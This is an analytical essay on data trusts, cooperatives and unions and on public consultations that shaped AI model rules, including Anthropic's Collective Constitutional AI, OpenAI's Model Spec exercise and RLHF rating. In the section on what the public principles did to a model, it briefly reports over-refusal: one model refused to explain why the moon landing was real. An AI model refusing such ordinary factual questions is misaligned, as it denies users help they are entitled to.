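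This method suits statistics better than AI training, because a trained model may have memorised individual records, unlike a statistic such as an average fare. The cooperative would also need enough computing power to train the model. Hardjono and Pentland want the cooperative to learn what its members need and use that knowledge to negotiate better services, rather than to sell members' data.

A data union aims to get its members a better deal from buyers. Some pay members in digital tokens, which may also carry voting rights. If anyone can buy the tokens, a buyer of the data could also buy influence over the union.

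The forms can overlap. Delacroix and Lawrence note that a trust's terms could require trustees to consult members continuously, in which case the trust would work much like a cooperative with stricter duties.

### How a trustee would license posts for AI training

Suppose that our nonfiction writer joins 50,000 Reddit users who set up a trust under English law. A licence would take five steps:

1. **The deed.** The founders write down what the trustee may license, to whom, for what fee, and how it will divide the income.
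2. **The rights.** Each member lets the trustee license her posts, whose copyright she still owns. She would also like it to obtain and delete her data for her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Britain has largely kept, gives her rights to do both. But Delacroix and Lawrence found that it lets a representative file complaints and go to court for her, without letting it exercise those rights. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, still describe this as an obstacle. She may have to request the file from Reddit herself and pass it on.
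3. **The data.** The trustee checks that the material really belongs to the members.
4. **The licence.** The trustee seeks offers and settles the price, the permitted uses and the date by which the buyer must delete its copies.
5. **The money.** The trustee deducts its fee and pays out the rest as the deed requires.

The fourth step is the weak point for Reddit posts, because Reddit can sell the same material under its user agreement. The trust would do better with data that nobody else can license.

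Suppose the trustee sells the data for £1 million despite a rival offer of £1.5 million on otherwise equal terms, and secretly takes a £100,000 consulting fee from the buyer. A member could ask for the accounts and then sue. Under trust law, as Delacroix and Lawrence explain, the trustee would have to show that it acted prudently, openly and with undivided loyalty, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim the member would have to prove that it had been careless. The court could order the trustee to hand over the secret fee or make up the £500,000 shortfall, and could also replace the trustee.

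This is a much stronger remedy than Reddit's users have, but somebody must be willing to sue, and the shortfall is only £10 a member, far less than a lawsuit costs. Delacroix and Lawrence also ask who would pay for a trustee's liability insurance, since a court order is worth little against a trustee with no money.

Lawyers disagree about whether such a trust is possible. A report for the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, argued that data is not property and so cannot be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trustee would hold the rights over the data, much as trustees commonly hold bank accounts, which are only rights to payment from a bank. *The Basics of Private and Public Data Trusts* (Lau, Penner and Wong, 2020) also concludes that a traditional trust is a sensible way to manage combined datasets. In the United States, however, trust law does not allow general data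 trusts, according to The Living Library's *Data types, data doubts, data trusts*.

### Toronto's data trust

The best-known proposal came from a company that wanted to collect the data. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a sensor-filled district on the city's lakefront. After a year of criticism over privacy, Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent "civic data trust" to decide who could collect and use data from the district's public spaces.

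Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned in October 2018. She had wanted every sensor to remove identifying details at the moment of collection, but learned that other companies in the project would not have to do so. Sidewalk Labs renamed the body the Urban Data Trust in its full plan of June 2019 and acknowledged that it would not legally be a trust.

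The plan gave the body a five-member board, including a community representative, and Sidewalk Labs would have needed the body's approval like anyone else. But Sidewalk Labs had drafted the guidelines for judging applications, including its own. It also wanted data without identifying details to be public by default, which would have suited any company able to analyse it at scale. People walking through the district would have had no vote, and their only practical way to opt out would have been to stay away.

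Waterfront Toronto had the power to reject the plan, and in October 2019 Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the data trust and leave these decisions to public authorities. The company abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty. The trust never operated, so nobody can know how its board would have behaved. The design still fits the definition of capture fairly well, because Sidewalk Labs wrote the rules meant to restrain it and the people affected could not enforce them.

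### Fifteen choirs and a gallery

Singers had much more influence over the UK Choral AI Dataset. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 British choirs for an exhibition at Serpentine, a London gallery, and worked with engineers to train AI models on the recordings. Serpentine's curators, legal experts and a data steward formed a "trusted data intermediary" to act for the singers.

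In a survey with over 100 responses, 4 percent of singers were uncomfortable with the two artists training a model for the exhibition, but more than 25 percent were uncomfortable with other people training one. A single yes-or-no consent form would not have shown that difference. More singers wanted credit for their choir (92 percent) than for themselves (34 percent).

The intermediary then used Polis, an online tool that groups voters by their opinions, to ask about licence terms. Two of the three groups it found were wary of public sharing and of commercial use. About 80 percent of voters were interested in non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and shared their own work under the same terms.

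The licence Serpentine (2025) published follows these views closely. It permits training for non-commercial art, education, research and private use, and requires credit. Developers who publish a model must let others use it under a similar non-commercial licence. Few other arrangements let an outsider trace people's opinions into a contract with AI developers.

The mandate was weaker than this suggests, because only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted in the Polis. Serpentine also decides whether to grant commercial requests, although its separate agreement with the singers sets terms for later uses. When a licence ends, it requires the developer to delete the recordings but not the models trained on them. People who have already received a published model can keep using it, because Serpentine chose an irrevocable Creative Commons licence for such models.

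Serpentine had a conflict of interest too. It acted as data trustee for a project it was also exhibiting, as The Art Newspaper (2024) reported. Delacroix and Lawrence would want an independent trustee. Ding and colleagues give no sign that Serpentine used its position against the choirs, and a gallery that works with artists has a reputation to protect. But the title of Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "Trust" in quotation marks, and the singers rely mostly on contracts with Serpentine.

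The dataset contains 483 recordings, according to Serpentine's *Data Card*. Looking after them took a team of curators, a data steward with research funding, and lawyers from two firms. A non-commercial licence brings in no fees to cover such costs.

Choksi and colleagues worked with three disability organisations, which adapted standard licence clauses for datasets of 400 photographs each. The organisations could forbid particular uses without creating a new body to hold the data. They still worried about how to detect and stop misuse, and a small organisation would struggle to do either.

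### Cooperatives and tokens in practice

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets people store their health data and decide which medical research may use it. Its members co-own it and decide how it uses their data. *Response to the UK Government Call for Evidence on Data Intermediaries* credits MIDATA's success to this structure and to a secure platform. MIDATA is a nonprofit and does not pay people for their data, so its pass-through share is zero by design. People join to support research and keep control of their records, so the zero share is not evidence of capture. But MIDATA's experience provides little evidence about whether a cooperative could earn money from AI companies for its members.

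Vana, a network whose developers also counted how few AI deals pay creators, is a test case closer to AI. More than 140,000 people contributed their Reddit data to train a model on the network, according to MIT's article on the company. They could obtain their posts and messages because Reddit lets users export them. Reddit accused Vana of exploiting the export system and banned the project's forum.

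Contributors received a stake in the model and a say over its use. The stake pays only if customers pay for the model, so the number of tokens a person holds is a poor guide to her income. The 140,000 members are also only about 0.1% of Reddit's current daily users. Google would have lost almost nothing if all of them had withheld their posts, because of the data externality.

Existing organisations with many members could in theory avoid this problem. Pentland, who co-wrote the credit-union proposal, told MIT Sloan that several states had asked credit unions to look into data cooperatives. The idea had not yet caught on, and his explanation was that "credit unions are conservative."

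### Registered intermediaries in Europe and India

The EU tried to create trustworthy data intermediaries through regulation. Its Data Governance Act, which took effect in September 2023, requires companies that connect people with those who want to use their data to register with a national authority. An intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes and must run the service through a separate legal entity. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interest.

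These are sensible rules against capture, but few intermediaries registered. Governments were partly to blame. In May 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 of the 27 member states for failing to appoint the responsible authorities or give them the necessary powers. The rules also limit how intermediaries can earn money. They can charge fees and offer supporting services such as storage, but they can't analyse the data and sell the results.

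In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the Act and moving a lighter version of these rules into another law. Registration would become voluntary, and an intermediary would no longer need a separate legal entity if it kept its service functionally separate. This would make the business cheaper to run but would also let an intermediary be part of a company that wants the data.

India plans to register "consent managers" under its 2023 data protection law. A consent manager runs a platform where people can give, review and withdraw permission to use their data. It must put users' interests first, avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use the data, and be unable to read the data that passes through it. Only Indian companies worth at least 20 million rupees, roughly $220,000, can register. Under the rules published in November 2025, registration was due to open a year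 later, so consent managers have hardly any track record yet.

India's "account aggregators", which do a similar job for financial data, are a more useful guide. People use them, for example, to send bank statements to a lender when they apply for a loan. The aggregators had handled more than 100 million consents by 2024. Applicants get a quicker decision, and lenders have a reason to pay for the service. But neither kind of intermediary bargains over the price of data, so this success does not show that a data union could win money from AI companies.

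### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users seldom think about who will own their data if a company fails. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters and other chatbots, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence, as Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

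Character.AI's chatbots had told users that their conversations were confidential. The company's privacy policy suggested that it could sell at least some of them, though the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). That office and 39 states asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who would advise the court on the sale. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one.

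The court had ordered the appointment by the end of November. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general also objected to a $10 million offer for the platform and its data, including chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Character.AI announced in early December that the winning bid was over $32 million, subject to court approval. User data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The bid, which covers the technology as well as the chats, comes to about $1.50 for each American account.

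The ombudsman and the attorneys general were intermediaries too, though no user had appointed them. They may have helped protect minors, but they intervened after the company had collected everything. A sale can also come with conditions. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its co-founder and a nonprofit research institute agreed to new limits on using customers' DNA data as part of their $305 million purchase, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). By that June, about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data.

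A trust could have given Character.AI's users stronger protection. A trustee's creditors generally cannot take what the trustee holds for other people, and Porcaro argues that a trust can protect assets when an organisation fails. If an independent trustee had controlled the chats and Character.AI had merely had access to them, the bankruptcy court could have sold the company's software, but the buyer would have needed the trustee's permission to use the chats.

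But the trust would have had to exist before the bankruptcy, and Character.AI had little reason to create one, since its chats were valuable to it partly because it controlled them. A trust would also have done less about models already trained on the chats. Porcaro suggests that trust remedies could let people claw back unauthorised "data derivatives", but any models Character.AI had trained with the trustee's permission would not be unauthorised.

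### Capture, or too few members?

Capture is a good explanation of what went wrong in Toronto, but it doesn't explain why so few data trusts and unions have grown large enough to matter. Most have had little money or power to capture. Vana's Reddit group had too few members to pressure AI companies, the choirs' licence earns no fees, and Europe's strict rules against self-dealing attracted few intermediaries.

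The cost of running a faithful intermediary makes recruitment harder. If the trust in the earlier example earned £1 million a year and spent £300,000 on staff, lawyers and insurance, each of its 50,000 members would receive £14. With 5,000 members and a tenth of the income, it would earn £100,000, too little to cover those costs. Recruitment is also harder because people can benefit without joining, for instance if a trust persuades a company to treat all users better. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this kind of free-riding among the main threats to shared control of AI resources.

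Failure to attract members and money therefore seems the better explanation, with legal obstacles to trustees exercising people's data rights as a contributing cause. But a shortage of money also raises the risk of capture, because an intermediary that can't cover its costs from members' fees needs a sponsor, and the organisations most willing to pay may be those that want the data.

Delacroix and Lawrence consider enrolling people automatically in publicly funded default trusts, much as some countries enrol workers in pension funds. This would solve the problem of recruiting enough members and remove the need for a corporate sponsor. It would also create millions of members who had never chosen their trustee and might not know they had one. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that the idea calls for great caution, and would require an easy way to opt out, frequent reminders about other trusts,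 and regular reviews of whether the default trust still serves its members.

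## From public consultation to the rules of a model

In a public input process, members of the public propose or vote on how an AI model should behave. They offer only their opinions, whereas members of a union or a data trust can at least threaten to withhold labor or data. A company can ignore these opinions with little consequence, and somebody has to select and rewrite them before engineers can train a model on them.

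The best-documented case is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit. Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that its own employees had compiled. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an alternative constitution, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the method in enough detail to trace individual statements through it. They came from the two organisations, so they were assessing their own work.

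One participant wrote that AI should be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities". Another wanted "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". Suppose the second participant was our nonfiction writer. Both statements survived every vote, but Anthropic has reported adding only the first to Claude's rules.

### The question and the people who answered it

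The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" In it, the organisers said they would use the rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that voters would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Anthropic and CIP had already limited the public's choice to rules for the chatbot's replies, which excluded who may use the chatbot and what it should be able to do.

The organisers also wrote 21 seed statements, examples that people could vote on from the start. In pilots without them, participants were confused and made off-topic suggestions. Seven of the seed statements came from Anthropic's existing constitution.

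A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools did not allow matching by race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this filter drew nonsense responses. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than discussing it and reading about it. The filter excluded people with no interest in chatbots, who may still have to deal with one at their bank.

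*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, says the company also considered recruiting participants through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. Those participants would have thought more about how AI treats minorities, but they would not have resembled the general public. Anthropic chose the representative sample as a manageable first step.

### Moderation and voting

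Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which CIP moderated without Anthropic, using criteria the two had agreed in advance. CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant or technically impossible, and reworded some statements so it could keep them. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

Removing duplicates does little to reduce participants' influence. The more important exclusions were proposals that could not be implemented through a constitution. For example, one participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity, and another wanted to keep it from people with criminal records. CIP had a sound technical reason to remove these, because training a model to prefer some replies over others cannot give it a way to call the police. But Anthropic's managers could have considered them as proposals about the product. The organisers published the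 data from before and after processing, so outsiders can check what they removed.

Participants voted on Polis, the online tool that the choirs' intermediary also used. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding one of their own. Huang and colleagues report 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each. Dividing that total by the 1,002 participants gives 38, so it probably includes votes from people whom the organisers later removed as invalid. With either average, a typical participant saw no more than about one in seven of the statements that survived moderation. Participants never discussed the statements with each other, which Huang and colleagues list as a weakness.

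### How Polis scores a statement

Polis first places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike end up close together. It then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two opinion groups, and each statement's group-aware consensus score was

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

The score runs from 0, when everyone in at least one group declines to agree, to 1, when everyone in both groups agrees. Suppose that group A has 700 people and group B has 300, and that they vote on three invented statements:

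| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit mistakes | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Never joke about religion | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.59 |
| Keep answers short | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 |

The rule about religion has the most support overall, but it gets the lowest score because two-fifths of the smaller group don't agree with it. The actual cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have passed.

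*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper that describes the process as promising, cautions that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". But with two groups, a statement can reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3 percent of each group agrees, which is much stricter than a simple majority. The score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for Polis to detect them as a group. People with disabilities probably belonged to both groups, so a rule that mattered to them needed broad support from everyone else, which the disability statement had.

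The organisers based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They knew that the training method worked with a constitution of that size, so they accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of those that survived moderation missed the cut-off.

Selecting for consensus also favours statements that hardly anyone could oppose. One resulting principle is to choose the response that is "most acceptable", and another is to choose the one that is "most worthwhile". Where the groups disagreed, the public constitution has no rule and the company's default remains. Anthropic's post gives two "conflicting public statements" as examples, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty, but the organisers had written both as seed statements.

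### From statements to principles

Staff from CIP and Anthropic merged similar statements by hand. They combined the disability statement with two others and turned the result into an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The instruction kept everything the disability statement's author had asked for.

Our writer's statement lost more when the staff merged it with two others into a principle about balanced and objective information on "all sides of a situation". The new version covers more topics than she had in mind but no longer mentions politics. Anthropic had considered leaving each statement as written and telling the model to choose the response most consistent with it, but decided that matching the familiar style of its own constitution was less risky for training.

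Merging also removed information about how many people had raised an idea. For instance, ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. Anthropic acknowledged in its post that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and that the team was unsure it had made the right choice.

The final text, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's version. The organisers estimated that about half the concepts overlapped. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid.

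The organisers' own seed statements account for some of this overlap. At least nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution with little change, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One of those five, on human rights and protection against discrimination, became Anthropic's first example of a public principle that resembles its own. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, given how many statements participants added. The votes for the seeds are evidence that participants accepted some of Anthropic's principles, but poor evidence that the public would have written the same principles unprompted.

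### What the public's principles did to a model

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, turns a principle into behaviour in four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two replies to a prompt.
2. A grader model picks the reply that better fits one of the principles.
3. Many such choices train another model to score replies.
4. The chatbot trains to produce replies that score well.

Anthropic trained two small models this way, one on the public constitution and one on its own, and kept everything else the same, including the prompts. This made the comparison fair, but it weakened the effect of the public's principles because the prompts had been chosen with Anthropic's constitution in mind. Anthropic calls reusing them "likely a mistake", since a principle has no effect if no prompt makes it relevant.

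Other technical choices probably mattered more than most of the principles. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate previous responses. Engineers fixed this by giving less weight to training data about harmlessness, a setting no participant had voted on.

The finished models were equally capable. The public model scored 72.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge and the other 72.4 percent, and their school mathematics scores were also close. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report a 22-point gap in harmlessness scores that is only just statistically significant, but they label the scores inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better. A gap that size would mean people preferred one model about 53 percent of the time.

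The models differed most clearly in social bias. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, and the improvement was especially large for disability. The disability principle may explain that improvement, but probably not the other eight. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and a year later *C3AI* (2025) noted that how far such models follow a specific principle "has yet to be investigated".

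On political surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans, from the most liberal to the most conservative, than those of the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. That may be what our writer wanted, since she had asked for balance. The public model was also more likely to answer factual questions. For example, it explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

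### What reached Claude

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) announced that the company had added one principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution. Under this principle, Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic had published most of the other principles in May 2023.

About half of the public's ideas were already in Claude's constitution, so the result was better than one principle out of 75 suggests. Still, dozens of principles were at least partly new, and Anthropic did not explain why it adopted only one. Participants had heard that their rules would directly instruct the company's chatbot, but only one new rule was added to the chatbot that people used. Anthropic has reported no change to Claude that came from our writer's statement.

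Anthropic has since replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and thank colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, describes the new document as an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to match the values in this document. A participant could no longer check a short list to see whether her idea had survived.

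### Which disagreements changed OpenAI's rules

OpenAI began by paying other people to design ways of consulting the public. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each through its Democratic Inputs programme to run experiments, but said these would not bind its decisions. It later set up a team to build on their work.

OpenAI's largest exercise since then concerned the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to twenty prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and could write criteria for a good answer. Ranking specific answers avoids a problem with Collective Constitutional AI, where people could agree on a principle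 such as "be respectful" and still disagree about what it requires.

But OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, it had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. That figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might interpret it differently.

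Participants had much less control than the organisers in both exercises:

| Stage | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Anthropic and CIP | OpenAI |
| Recruitment | Anthropic and CIP, through a survey company | OpenAI |
| Moderation | CIP | OpenAI |
| Voting | Participants | Participants |
| Aggregation | A formula, with a cut-off set by the organisers | OpenAI, with the help of an AI model |
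| Rewriting as rules | Staff of CIP and Anthropic | OpenAI researchers and an AI model |
| Training and deployment | Anthropic | OpenAI, after an internal review |

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new version allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Both versions forbid content that manipulates individuals or groups by exploiting their characteristics.

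OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said matched its existing intentions but needed more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of all three decisions.

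OpenAI treated the change it adopted as a clarification, because participants wanted something the Model Spec already intended but expressed unclearly. The public's views therefore changed the wording where they agreed with the company's aims, but had no immediate effect where they required a new policy or product. OpenAI never asked participants whether its proposed changes reflected what they had meant. It did publish two of its refusals with reasons, which critics can dispute. Anthropic did not do this for the public principles it left out of Claude.

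### Meta's forums and the exercises of 2026

Meta's community forums give participants more time to think. The company worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which surveys a sample of people before and after they deliberate. In between, participants receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The October 2023 forum on generative AI included about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that drew on past conversations or seemed human, as long as users knew about it.

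The second survey records a more informed opinion than a quick vote on Polis. But Meta still decided what to do with the resulting percentages. A finding that people accept humanlike chatbots also suits a company that wants to build them, although the condition about telling users could restrict the company.

In January 2026, OpenAI released the criteria that participants in its 2025 exercise had written or rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the data. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict with each other. The core version usually keeps four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

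For a prompt about universal basic income, several criteria in the full version call for arguments on both sides. Under another, the model should stay neutral unless overwhelming evidence shows that such an income would help or hurt the American economy. The core version keeps the request for pros and cons but leaves out the exception for overwhelming evidence. Our writer would be pleased with the balance, but a model that followed only the core version would have no instruction to take a side when the evidence was that strong.

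The full version also limits how much the number of raters matters. It scores an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rate a criterion at 4 out of 10, it weighs 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 8 also weighs 8. Because participants didn't see each other's additions, a single enthusiastic author can have a large influence.

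Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. They are therefore useful for predicting a group's preferences but much less reliable for any one member's. OpenAI presents the data as a research tool and notes that its examples express participants' views, not its own.

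Anthropic has moved towards consulting people it invites. It says it asked people from different fields and traditions to comment on the values in Claude's constitution, then began a wider project whose first discussions were with religious, philosophical and cultural communities. A theologian can explain a moral tradition in far more depth than a survey respondent. But nobody elected these people to speak for their communities, and Anthropic chose whom to ask.

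### Participation-washing and the ladder

Mona Sloane and her co-authors use "participation-washing" to mean presenting superficial involvement as real influence. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and contend that current practices often exploit communities when they should empower them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument.

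The charge fits the invitation to Collective Constitutional AI better than it fits the research. Participants got less influence over Anthropic's chatbot than they were promised in the invitation, while the company gained publicity and a useful finding about bias. But Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their results expressed the will of the American public. Anthropic also listed its judgement calls in detail, including several it regretted. A company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do that.

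The evidence that CIP captured the process is weak. CIP alone controlled moderation and could have removed statements that were awkward for Anthropic, but its published criteria and data show no sign that it did. Participants lost most of their influence afterwards, when Anthropic decided what to put into Claude. Neither they nor CIP had any published right to insist that it include more.

The older standard for judging such exercises is Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, published in 1969. Its eight rungs rise from manipulation, through informing and consultation, to partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Elmqvist and colleagues report that Eric Corbett and others applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI and found that most projects only informed or consulted people. Another review, by Fernando Delgado and others, found that most participation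 came after developers had made the main design decisions. Collective Constitutional AI fits both findings, since the public chose principles for a training method that already existed.

The Democracy Levels framework applies a similar idea to AI governance. Bachmann and colleagues describe its levels as ranging from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. This separates the quality of a consultation from the power it carries. Even if OpenAI recruited 100,000 people instead of 1,000 and gave them a week to deliberate, the exercise would still be a consultation as long as an internal review could reject any result. Meta's forums are better than a quick poll for finding out what people think, but they don't give people more control.

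Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that community participation can do much about the largest models, because training one can cost more than a billion dollars. They focus on systems that others build on top of these models, where local knowledge can shape the data and the rules. They also point to a project in which volunteers, many without formal training, did much of the research and helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages. But a translation system is far smaller than Claude, and if communities built on top of a large model, a company would still control that model.

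### Why companies keep the final decision

OpenAI's best argument for its veto is that some risks can't be seen in a single example. A participant may find one message written for one undecided voter harmless, but a system that sends a different message to each of ten million voters could distort an election. Participants judged each case in isolation, and OpenAI had not asked them to weigh such trade-offs. This seems a good reason to reject tailored political content, even though many people wanted it.

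Other considerations in the review were practical, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. OpenAI also weighed the public's preferences against product changes already under way, which is a much weaker reason to overrule people. It warns that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially those at the platform level, which users cannot override.

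Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented Constitutional AI. A nonprofit such as CIP can collect and publish the public's principles, but it depends on the company to train a model on them and to report the result honestly.

These are reasons for a company to have a say over individual rules, but they do not explain why it should also choose the questions and review the answers in private. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls collective alignment a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That describes the goal better than it describes the 2025 exercise, in which the company could decline anything.

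### Should the public decide at all?

Some philosophers doubt that more public control would always be better. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare democratic approaches, in which the people affected choose a model's rules, with approaches that defer to experts on ethics and other norms. They point out that Constitutional AI is compatible with both, because it puts rules into a model without determining who should write them.

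One argument for democracy is that crowds can be wise. Suppose three people vote on a question that has a correct answer, and each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right 64.8 percent of the time, and it becomes more reliable as the crowd grows. But if each person is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time and gets worse as more people join. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could also vote, and that the argument assumes moral questions have correct answers. Many supporters of democratic alignment start by doubting that assumption.

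Another argument is that people know their own interests best. This is plausible for the disability principle, which no seed statement had proposed. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and that supporters of democracy should compare it with real experts rather than assume experts are biased.

They find more promise in an argument about coercion. Since nobody can prove which values are right, a company that builds its own values into a model may be imposing them on users, and a vote among those affected might make this legitimate. The argument works only if four things are true:

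- a model's rules can really coerce its users
- this coercion would be illegitimate without a vote
- a vote would make it legitimate
- deferring to experts could not achieve the same.

It is doubtful that the first condition is met while a dissatisfied user can switch to another chatbot. It would be easier to meet if one company dominated the market. The third condition is a problem for every exercise so far. A vote by 1,002 Americans who already followed AI news cannot authorise rules for Claude's users in India. Choosing citizens by lot can be democratic, as Steingrüber and Baum accept, but a screened survey panel from one country is far from a lottery among everyone affected.

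Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining the two approaches. The public could, for example, identify the considerations that matter, and experts could then add to them or veto some. OpenAI's exercise looks similar in that participants ranked answers and specialists then reviewed the proposals, but those specialists worked for OpenAI, whose product the rules would govern. The case for deferring to experts depends on their judgement, which an independent panel could also provide.

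## Raters, averages and AI delegates that stand in for people

Public consultations happen occasionally, but AI companies pay people called raters to judge their models' answers every day. Raters stand in for everyone else who will use the models, and researchers are testing software that could do the same job.

### From the guidelines to the reward model

The usual method of training on these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has five steps:

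1. The AI company or its vendor writes guidelines that define a good answer.
2. A labelling vendor, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, recruits raters and checks their work.
3. A rater reads a prompt with two or more answers and picks the one that fits the guidelines best.
4. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer.
5. The chatbot goes through further training that pushes it towards high-scoring answers.

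Raters control only the third step. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases and favoured applicants who agreed with them. The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Raters agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, but most comparisons went to a single rater to save money, so nobody could tell which ones raters would have disagreed on.

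*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, as at OpenAI. They can provide independent evidence, for instance about what a community finds offensive. Or they can have authority, meaning their choices count because of whom they represent. Anthropic's early work came closer to the second role, since it let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter raters by agreement. Authority requires a random or representative group and a company that agrees to be bound by the group's choices, and ordinary rating work has neither.

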